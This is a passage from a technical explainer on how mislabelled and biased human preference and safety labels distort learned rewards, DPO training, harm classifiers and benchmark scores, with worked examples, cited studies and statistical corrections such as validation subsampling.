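Uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compares directly. Suppose answer X has a true score of 6, and people compare it only with answer Z, which scores 0. Answer Y has a true score of 4, and people compare it only with an intermediate answer that scores 2, which they also compare with Z. With a flip rate of 20%, the learned reward puts X 1.38 points above Z. The two gaps between Y and Z each shrink from 2 points to about 0.99, which puts Y 1.97 points above Z and therefore above X.

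Wrong labels don't always change how a learned reward ranks answers. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. If the feature differences between answers are spread evenly in all directions, and the chance that a label is flipped doesn't depend on those differences, all the fitted weights shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

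### Labels that never disagree

If every pair were labeled in favor of the better answer, the Bradley-Terry fit would have no finite solution, because widening the reward gap between the two answers would always lower the loss. The loss for a correctly ordered pair is 0.31 when the gap is one point, 0.0067 at five points and 0.00005 at ten.

The model infers the strength of a preference from how often labels disagree. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer C to D, the reward gaps are 2.20 and 0.41. A developer who treats every minority label as an error and reverses it ends up with unanimous labels for both pairs and can no longer tell the strong preference from the slight one.

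Afsharrad and colleagues prove a similar result for labels that also record how much better an answer is. If a reward model already places every training pair at the right level of preference, scaling up all its scores and the boundaries between levels by the same factor lowers the loss further. They therefore add a penalty for large boundaries.

Datasets often have only one label per pair, so no pair has conflicting labels. A large enough network could then fit every label, right or wrong, and keep widening the gap between the two answers' rewards. Only similar pairs give information about how strong a preference is, for instance if raters choose the more detailed answer in 70 of 100 comparable cases. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise large rewards. This keeps the rewards finite, but their size depends partly on when training stops or how strong the penalty is.

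Having only one label per comparison also limits how well anyone can find the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues calculate that if flipped and correct labels are equally common, even the best possible test for a flip, using the true gap d between the two answers, is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). That is 27% for a gap of one point and 5% for three points. To find every flip among 40,000 comparisons, nearly all the gaps would have to be around 10.6 points (the natural logarithm of 40,000) or more. With a gap that large, fewer than three people in 100,000 would choose the worse answer.

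Labels on close calls are the hardest to check, and they also determine the scale of the reward. Luo and colleagues point out that clear-cut pairs show which features people like, but only close calls show how strongly they like them.

Asking raters how much better one answer is than another adds information about the strength of their preference, and some errors in these graded labels do little harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level, their reward model's average score on the benchmark RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they shifted every label. The score with the original labels was 0.843. The model learns the boundaries between levels from the data, so it can adjust to raters who use "much better" too often. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no visible harm.

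### Errors that lean one way

If people are evenly split between two answers, random flips cannot create a preference, because the formula gives 50% at any flip rate. Systematic error can create one even then. Suppose raters' bias towards longer answers adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer one. The learned reward will include that 0.5, so a longer answer that is 0.3 points worse will score 0.2 points higher. More labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

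*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could produce such a lean, because raters under sustained strain, perhaps from reading about violence and abuse, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a comforting answer by δ, the overall share of labels for such answers rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which is a reward gap of 0.12.

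Such a small gap can still have a large effect on the chat model, because it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / λ). This factor is 1.1 when λ is 1 and 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

Shared conditions also make a lean harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within each group are correlated at 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the size of the lean.

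These numbers are illustrations. Nobody has measured the effect in preference labels, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that, if their hypothesis is right, raters will favor validation more as they see more disturbing material, and the trained models will be unusually comforting about loneliness or loss but not about neutral topics. Only companies with records of individual raters can check the first prediction.

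More direct evidence shows that reward models favor certain styles. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models for a preference for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add more of the feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists.

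Some of these leans were already in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. But the reward models favored these features more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A slight lean in the labels probably doesn't explain this difference on its own, so training may have amplified that lean.

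Despite the paper's title, the reward models favored the more flattering answer at a similar or lower rate than people did. People chose it about half the time, while general-purpose language models used as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models' choices still differed from the human majority's in 40.6% of these cases, but when opinion is evenly divided, even a good reward model's choices will often differ from the majority vote of three people.

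Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated feature lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, where the models had not been more biased than people. This remedy requires someone to decide in advance which features are faults, and the 65.5% preference for lists, for example, could be a bias or a reasonable taste.

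### One reward for people who want different things

A learned reward can misrepresent people even if every label is correct. If 70% of people want thorough answers and 30% want brief ones, the fitted reward is 0.85 higher for thorough answers. It would also be 0.85 higher if everyone shared the same mild preference for them. A chat model trained on this reward will tend to give everyone thorough answers.

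With three or more answers, the fitted reward may not follow the majority. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels every pair without a mistake. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, and B always beats C. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives C a score of 0, A 1.24 and B 1.55. B comes first although 60% of people prefer A to B, because B wins 70% of all its comparisons and A wins only 60%. Without C in the data, A would come first.

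Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When a dataset mixes people with different preferences without recording who they are, fitting a reward in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the others. They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread can alert developers to conflicting preferences that a single score would not show.

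Removing people's inconsistencies can also change which answer the labels favour. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and choose it 90% of the time. The labels then favour B by 60 to 40. If everyone always chose the answer they prefer on reflection, the labels would favour A by 60 to 40. If people waver more when they care less, making the labels consistent removes information about how much each group cares.

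### Swapping labels on purpose

To measure the effect of random errors, Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the results. At each swap rate, Wu trained five copies of a model with 86 million parameters and three of a model with 2 billion, then tested them all on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

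| Training labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

As more labels were swapped, accuracy (the share of test pairs where the reward model's preference matches the label) barely changed at first, while the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve to these gaps and estimated that they halve at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

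The flip-rate formula predicts the contrast, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. But it does not fit the larger model. Under the formula, swapping a quarter of the labels should shrink every gap by at least half, whatever errors the data already contained. Wu's models went through the data only once, so their scores need not match the label frequencies exactly. The estimate for the larger model also rests on only three training runs per swap rate.

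HH-RLHF already contained errors before the swaps. If errors are equal and independent, 63% agreement implies a flip rate of 24.5%. Swapping 16.3% of the labels would then raise that rate to about 33%.

The smaller model's choices changed much more than its accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, it chose differently from the model trained on unswapped labels on 11.3% of the test pairs, but its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. Its choices must therefore have gone from agreeing with the label to disagreeing on about 6% of the pairs, and the other way on about 5%. Some of these changes may be due to chance in training, since two models trained on the same labels would not agree perfectly.

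Random errors also made the reward depend more on answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, but the model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length.

The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both types of model, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second. Luo and colleagues argue that close comparisons carry the information about scale, which could explain why the gaps shrank so much but not why so many choices changed.

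The finding is worrying because real mistakes may well be concentrated on close calls. Wu's evidence for this comes from language models used as judges. When falsely told that they had chosen the other answer, the models were more likely to accept the claim if their original preference had been weak.

Wu also tested whether the damaged rewards led to worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidate answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then graded the picks. The picked answers beat a random answer by 0.335 when the model that picked them was trained on unswapped labels, and by almost nothing when half of its training labels had been swapped.

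However, even the model trained on 50% swapped labels gave its top-ranked answer a higher score as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were unrelated to answer quality, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who looked only at the rising reward would think the selected answers were improving.

The experiment shows how far swapped labels change which answers are selected, but not whether people would have noticed a difference or how much worse the selected answers are for users. The grades come from a reward model that was itself trained on HH-RLHF, and with unswapped labels, the same kind of model both picked the answers and graded them.

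Wu used a more sensitive test than accuracy, comparing five models trained on swapped labels with five trained on the originals, and could detect even 10% corruption. But the test requires a dataset known to be clean, or at least cleaner, which most developers don't have.

### A correction that needs the flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can cancel its effect on average. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's reward is the change in its log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant. These rewards enter the Bradley-Terry loss as usual. The robust version replaces the loss for each label with

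[ (1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label ] / (1 − 2e).

In the football example, correcting for a flip rate of 20% changes the loss from 0.31 to −0.02 for a label in favour of Spain, and from 1.31 to 1.65 for one in favour of England. If the true label is Spain, the recorded label will be Spain 80% of the time and England 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.31, the same as the uncorrected loss for the true label.

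The correction needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to guarantee the same quality as clean labels, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. It also makes the problem of unlimited gaps worse. At a flip rate of 20%, each point added to an already large gap lowers the corrected loss by about 0.33, so the loss has no lower limit if a network can fit every label.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After they flipped 40% of the labels, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the result from 0.78 to 0.94. They had removed close calls in advance, so almost every remaining pair had a clearly better answer.

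For other data, the flip rate is usually unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out labels, but those labels usually contain the same kinds of errors.

### Corrections for individual labels

A single flip rate treats obvious and difficult comparisons alike. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the rate depend on the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and the model's current reward gap between them. The method alternates between estimating these flip rates and training the chat model. If the estimates are right, then with unlimited data it gives the same result as training on clean labels.

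With 40% of the labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for the version with a constant flip rate. However, Xu and colleagues created the flips with a formula based on the same kinds of features their method looks for. They made the test harder by restricting the method to length, but real raters may make mistakes for reasons that none of these features capture.

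The method also cannot represent a rater bias towards longer answers. It uses the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which one is longer. It can learn that raters make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they make mistakes mainly when the shorter answer is better.

Luo and colleagues go further and give each label its own weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference, they replace it with

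w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p).

At a weight of 1 the label is used as given, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with up to 30% of the labels randomly flipped. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO is another method from 2026 that corrects labels individually.

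| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Individual weights (RW-DPO) | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods did as well with 30% of the labels flipped as with none, but they didn't do so by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added. They may help mainly by reducing the influence of labels that are hard for the model to fit, whether or not those labels are wrong.

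The unflipped labels may also be wrong. Wu mentions that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that fixing the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The judge in Luo and colleagues' experiment was a reward model, so answers that reward models score highly for bad reasons would also count as wins.

Systematic errors remain difficult for these methods. In simulations with known true rewards, Luo and colleagues made the label flips depend on a feature unrelated to quality. They measured error as the angle between the fitted and true feature weights, which shows how far the learned reward favours the wrong features. RW-DPO reduced this error only from 0.591 to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a fit to the correct labels. The method estimates each label's reliability using a model trained on all the labels, so if the errors have already skewed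 that model, it will tend to rate wrong labels as reliable and right ones as unreliable.

### What accurate labels leave open

Even a reward model that is almost always right can produce a bad chat model. Suppose a chat model can give 10,000 equally likely answers to a prompt. The reward model correctly scores 9,999 of them at 0 and wrongly scores a harmful one at 10. Its average error is only 0.001 points. But with λ = 1, the formula for ideal training raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.01% to 69%. With λ = 2, it rises only to 1.5%, but the stronger penalty also limits what the chat model can learn from correct scores.

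*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, which here means a good chat model. But for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to a bad policy. Penalties for moving away from the starting model do not remove the problem in general. The average error is measured on the answers in the dataset, but training makes the chat model favour the highest-scoring answers, which may be rare in the data.

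Some kinds of answers may not appear in the data. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee for robust DPO assumes that the starting model's answers vary in every feature that affects the reward. Suppose instead that both answers in every training pair are in English. Adding 100 points to the score of every French answer would not change the difference in scores within any training pair, so the loss would stay the same. How the reward model scores French answers then depends on how the network generalises from English, however accurate the labels are.

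## What do wrong labels do to a harm classifier and its test scores?

Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so even a low error rate on them produces many wrong "harmful" labels. Suppose 1% of messages are truly harmful, and raters label 2% of the harmless messages "harmful" (a = 0.02) and 20% of the harmful ones "harmless" (b = 0.2). Raters would then label 100,000 messages as follows.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
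|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

Only 2.18% of the labels are wrong. But 2.78% of the messages carry a harm label, and just 29% of those are truly harmful.

The overall error rate is a poor measure of how much wrong labels damage a classifier. If raters missed all 1,000 harmful messages in a set of 100,000 and made no other mistakes, only 1% of the labels would be wrong, but a classifier could learn nothing about harm from them. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about wildlife records from Kenya. Records of this kind can determine payments for conservation. When experts corrected the species labels, a measure of biodiversity fell from 8.16 to 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common,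 closely related species changes little.

### How the cut-off moves

A harm classifier estimates a probability of harm from the text. Take a group of messages that look alike to the classifier, and let p be the share of them that are truly harmful. Raters give a harm label to a share 1 − b of the harmful ones and a share a of the harmless ones, so the share with a harm label is

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p = 0.02 + 0.78p.

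With enough data, a classifier trained on these labels learns this number instead of p. The number ranges from 2% for messages that are certainly harmless to 80% for messages that are certainly harmful. Because the number rises with p, the classifier still ranks messages correctly, as it would for any error rates that total less than 1.

The trouble starts when a developer chooses a cut-off. If the chatbot blocks messages with a learned probability above 0.5, it blocks those for which

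0.02 + 0.78p > 0.5, or p > 0.48 / 0.78 ≈ 0.62.

Suppose 1,000 messages look alike and 550 of them are harmful. The classifier has learned to give each one a 45% probability of being harmful, so the chatbot lets them all through. To block messages that are more likely harmful than not, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to 41%.

How much harm gets through depends on how many messages fall between the two cut-offs. If the text always determined whether a message is harmful, p would always be 0 or 1, and a cut-off of 0.5 would separate harmful from harmless messages perfectly despite the wrong labels. The direction of the shift depends on the cut-off. The learned and true probabilities are equal at a / (a + b), which is 9% here. A cautious developer who sets a cut-off below 9% will block more than intended, and with a cut-off below 2% the chatbot will block every message.

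A badly placed cut-off can make a classifier miss a danger even when it ranks the scenes correctly. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, gave models a question about the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. A small model called Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of "unsafe" at 8.5% when the question came with a photograph taken from above a rail yard, and at 26.9% when the photograph was taken by someone standing on the track. Both are below the 50% cut-off, so the model labelled both scenes safe. A lower cut-off would help whether or not wrong training labels caused the error.

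### A perfect classifier with a poor score

Developers often test a classifier on labels from the same process that produced the training data. Suppose a perfect classifier flags exactly the 1,000 harmful messages in the example. Only 800 of those have a harm label, out of 2,780 messages labeled harmful in total, so the classifier appears to catch 29% of harms, and its other 200 flags look like false alarms. It agrees with 97.8% of the labels, compared with 97.2% for a classifier that never flags anything.

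A classifier that copied the raters' labels exactly would get a perfect score, but it would miss 200 harmful messages, and 71% of its flags would be wrong. No classifier can copy mistakes that raters make at random, because nothing in the text predicts them. But if raters routinely label questions about poisonous plants as harmful, a classifier can learn to do the same, and its test score will improve.

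Random labelling mistakes can also make the worse of two classifiers look better. Suppose raters correctly label 80% of harmful messages and 98% of harmless ones. Missing a harmful message then counts as a mistake 80% of the time, but catching one also counts as a mistake 20% of the time, so each miss adds only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 mistakes to the apparent total on average. Each false alarm adds 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. If one classifier misses 100 harmful messages and raises 80 false alarms, and another misses 200 and raises no false alarms, the first makes fewer actual mistakes, 180 against 200. But on the raters' labels, the first appears to make about 137 more mistakes than a perfect classifier, and the second only 120 more.

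Even a high score on correct labels doesn't prove that a classifier detects harm. In the image benchmark MSSBench chat, Barrios and Barrios noticed that the unsafe images tended to be larger. A rule that calls an image unsafe if its longest side exceeds 640 pixels matched 82.3% of the labels. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat this rule. When they selected cases in which size didn't predict the label, the rule did no better than chance.

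### Corrections for known error rates

If a and b are known, the share of messages that are truly harmful can be recovered from the labels. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (observed share − a) / (1 − a − b) = (0.0278 − 0.02) / 0.78 = 0.01.

Egami and Shin's correction for individual labels gives the same result when averaged over a dataset.

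When harm is rare, this estimate depends heavily on a. If the developer believed a was 1.5%, the formula would put the true share at 1.6%. With 2.5% it would give 0.4%, and with 3% a negative share. A mistake about b matters much less, since using 30% instead of 20% would still give 1.15%. A developer who estimates the two rates from a re-checked sample therefore needs to know the rate for harmless messages very precisely.

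Wrong labels also make harm look less strongly related to other features of a message. Suppose 10% of messages that mention a weapon are harmful, compared with 1% of the rest. The true odds of harm are then 11 times as high for messages that mention a weapon. But 9.8% of those messages are labelled harmful, compared with 2.78% of the others, so the odds in the labels are only 3.8 times as high. In 1999 the statistician John Neuhaus showed that ignoring such errors in regressions with a yes-or-no outcome biases the estimated effects, often badly. If the two error rates are known and are the same for every message, fitting a + (1 − a − b)p to the labels instead of p corrects the bias.

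Natarajan and colleagues did something similar for classifiers in 2013 by changing the loss. For an item labelled "harmful", the corrected loss is

[ (1 − a) × loss for "harmful" − b × loss for "harmless" ] / (1 − a − b),

and for an item labelled "harmless" it is

[ (1 − b) × loss for "harmless" − a × loss for "harmful" ] / (1 − a − b).

The robust version of DPO described earlier is the special case in which the two rates are equal. In the example, the corrected loss for a harm label is 1.26 times the loss for "harmful" minus 0.26 times the loss for "harmless". *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) restates the result that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the true labels.

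*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends this approach to deep networks and many classes. It assumes that all items within a class are equally likely to be mislabeled. The paper calls this an approximation and notes that little was known at the time about errors that depend on the individual item.

### Errors that depend on the text or the group

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) shows a case where this assumption fails. In several widely used datasets, features of African American English were correlated with labels for toxic language. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. The correlation alone does not prove that the labels were wrong, but raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably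 written in. Some of the original labels therefore probably came from misreading the dialect.

A follow-up by Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), linked such labels to the raters' own views. Raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If those ratings were mistaken, the raters' error rate varied with the apparent writer of a harmless text and with the target of a harmful one.

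A developer cannot correct errors like these with one overall rate. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 messages are in a certain dialect, and 1% of messages in each group, dialect and non-dialect, are harmful. Raters mislabel 11% of harmless messages in the dialect and 1% of other harmless messages, so the overall rate is still 2%. The table shows what happens if the developer uses that overall rate to correct each group.

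| | With a harm label | Corrected with a = 2% | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 11.7% | 12.4% | 1% |
| Other messages | 1.8% | −0.3% | 1% |
| All messages | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1% |

The correction gives the right total for the dataset, so a developer who checked only that would see nothing wrong. Yet messages in the dialect appear 12 times as likely to be harmful as they are. A classifier that can recognise the dialect will learn to give even the most innocent message in it an 11% probability of being harmful. If the developer blocks everything above 10%, the chatbot will block every message in that dialect.

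Using separate rates for each group would solve the problem in this example, but the developer has to know which groups matter, and they may be divided by topic or style. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of harmless answers labeled "unsafe" in *BeaverTails*. One describes the foxglove plant and warns that it can be toxic, another gives statistics on who drives taxis, and a third compares the injuries from pellet guns and BB guns. The researchers also found answers labeled "safe" in another dataset, *HarmBench*, that helped with a crime, including one to a person who asked about drug synthesis and claimed to be a researcher. They picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. But the examples suggest that raters may be too strict with sensitive subjects and too lenient with respectable-sounding requests.

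### How many labels in safety datasets are wrong?

Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary widely, partly because researchers check labels in very different ways. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (November 2026) reported a check that required no new judgments. A 33,396-row release of *BeaverTails* contained only 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs, each appearing at least twice. For 3,075 of these pairs, or 28%, the copies had conflicting labels. If every pair has one correct label, at least 9% of the rows must be wrong.

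The reason for the conflicts is unknown, but the copies could be the verdicts of different workers, who disagreed about safety 18.3% of the time. At that rate, three workers would not all agree on 27.5% of pairs. The main evaluation in *Feedback Gerrymandering* used the label on the first copy of each pair, so when labels conflicted, the order of rows in a file determined which classifier answer counted as correct.

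Language models often judge which labels are wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automatic score to flag 450 of the 8,552 preference pairs in the HH-RLHF test set as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of their labels to be wrong. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models rejected 118 labels, and all three rejected only 38. The error count is therefore about five times as high when Gemini alone decides as when all three models have to agree. Flagged labels were judged wrong only about 1.7 times as often as random ones, so most of the labels that Gemini would reject are probably among the 8,102 pairs that the score did not flag.

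These errors affect test scores. On the 191 labels that Gemini rejected, three other language models disagreed with the human label 73 to 83% of the time, and the test would count each disagreement as a mistake. But language models can share mistakes, as Koomullil found, so these disagreements don't independently prove that the human labels were wrong.

The result of a label check depends on whether the people checking see the existing label first. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether models can apply a stated policy to images. People who saw the benchmark's answers judged 95% of them reasonable. People who classified the images without seeing the answers matched them 88% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 90% on the other. Some of the difference may come from mistakes by the people who judged blind, but accepting an answer as reasonable is also easier than arriving at it independently.

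The lowest estimate comes from a check of this easier kind. For *ATBench* (2026), graduate students with experience in AI safety reviewed 1,000 records of AI agents and decided whether each record supported its "safe" or "unsafe" label. They changed only five of these labels, but they made 165 corrections to more detailed labels on the unsafe records, such as the source of the risk or the way the agent failed. A dataset can therefore be nearly free of errors for one purpose and not for another. Language models and fixed rules had already filtered the records, so the low error rate for "safe" and "unsafe" labels may not apply to labels from ordinary crowdworkers.

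Suleymanov and colleagues built CourtGuard, a system in which language models argue for and against an answer using written safety policies, and another language model then decides. Where CourtGuard's decision differed from a dataset's label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers reversed the label only if all three agreed with that decision. They reversed 14.67% of the labels in a sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in a sample from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot.

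Requiring three people to agree makes each reversal more credible. But nobody reviewed labels that matched CourtGuard's, so errors shared by the system and the original raters stayed in the data. The new labels may well be better, but the procedure favours CourtGuard in any later comparison, because every reversal turns one of its apparent mistakes into a success. Across 1,785 test items, the accuracy of one version of CourtGuard rose from 85.5% to 90.7%. A rival method in which several AI judges vote had been slightly ahead, at 85.7%, but rose only to 89.2%.

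An older paper, *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023), estimated that an average of about 6% of labels were wrong in 11 datasets built from public safety data. The estimate came from an algorithm that compares each label with the labels of similar texts. The algorithm can find an isolated mistake, but if raters mislabel every text in a dialect, the similar texts all have the same wrong label and the algorithm misses the errors.

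### "Safer" does not mean "safe"

Some labels correctly answer the question raters were given but not the one a developer wants answered. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset, records which of two answers is safer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in 43,452 pairs, and it labelled 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe. In one pair, the user asks how to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. The preferred answer discusses where to put the plate, while the other only asks whether anything would help.

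The AI judge probably did not overcount unsafe answers. On 200 other answers, two of the researchers agreed with its ratings 93% of the time. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it rated an answer safe and they considered it unsafe.

Kumar and colleagues' own figures don't support their description of the dataset's safety labels as "effectively inverted". The table shows what those figures imply for PKU-SafeRLHF and for HH-RLHF, which the team filtered the same way.

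| GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer safe, other unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred answer unsafe, other safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the last row contains pairs whose preference label is reversed. In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both answers are unsafe, but one can still be safer than the other. In most HH-RLHF pairs, both answers are safe, and raters may have preferred the more helpful one. The 82.2% is therefore the error rate that results from reading "safer" as "safe", not the error rate of the preference labels.

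That misreading would seriously distort a harm classifier. Suppose a developer labels every preferred answer in PKU-SafeRLHF "harmless" and every other answer "harmful". If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are correct, 11% of the answers that are actually harmless and 46% of those that are actually harmful get the wrong label. If these error rates are uniform within each group, a classifier that learns the labels' probabilities and flags answers at 0.5 or above will flag only those whose true probability of being harmful is at least about 0.90.

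The misreading is avoidable because the data also include a separate "safe" or "unsafe" label for each answer. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, used these labels to find pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. They still had an AI model relabel the data and two other safety datasets by type of harm, because their criteria differed from those used for the existing labels.

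Suleymanov and colleagues stress that reversing a label does not mean the original was wrong, since the reversal often reflects a different policy or a different object of judgment. In BeaverTails, the label covers the whole exchange, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal could count as safe. In ToxicChat, some harmful requests have no recorded answer. The label "toxic" is right for the request, but if the task is to judge answers, there is nothing harmful to flag.

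A new policy can make a label wrong without any change to the text. In one conversation from the JailJudge dataset, a user asks how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the chatbot explains how to mix them. The original label was "safe", but Suleymanov and colleagues changed it to "unsafe" because their policy forbids presenting false information as fact. A developer whose policy covers only violence and crime could reasonably keep the old label. The rates a and b also depend on the policy, so a developer who changes the policy has to estimate them again, even if the texts, raters and labels stay the same.

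## How can re-checking a random subsample bound the bias?

To correct for wrong labels, a developer needs to know how often they are wrong, which can't be learned from the labels alone. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* for language models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. Whatever labels the models produce, the true share of harmful texts could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the models might give harmful and harmless texts the same mix of labels. Assuming that harmful texts get at least as many harm labels as harmless ones doesn't help, since they could still get equally many. Without outside information, an interval that contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, must run from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

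A developer can get the missing information from a validation subsample, which is a part of the data drawn at random, with known probabilities, and labeled again by a more careful procedure. The new labels are the reference labels. Suppose for now that they are always correct.

### Drawing the sample

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the quantity of interest, such as the share of harmful texts or the flip rate.
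2. Give every item a known chance of selection, above zero, and let a random number generator pick.
3. Label the selected items again without showing anyone the first label.
4. Count how many labels change, and in which direction, and calculate error rates with intervals.
5. Work out the quantity of interest for every error rate in the interval.

Random selection matters because reviewing only suspicious labels, as was done for CourtGuard, gives little information about the rest. It is also important to hide the first label from reviewers, because people are more likely to accept a label they are shown than to choose it themselves, as the checks of *PolicyShiftGuard* showed.

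Drawing single items is also better than drawing whole batches. Suppose a developer picks ten raters at random and re-checks 100 labels from each. If errors by the same rater are correlated at 0.1, these 1,000 labels are about as informative as 92 drawn individually at random.

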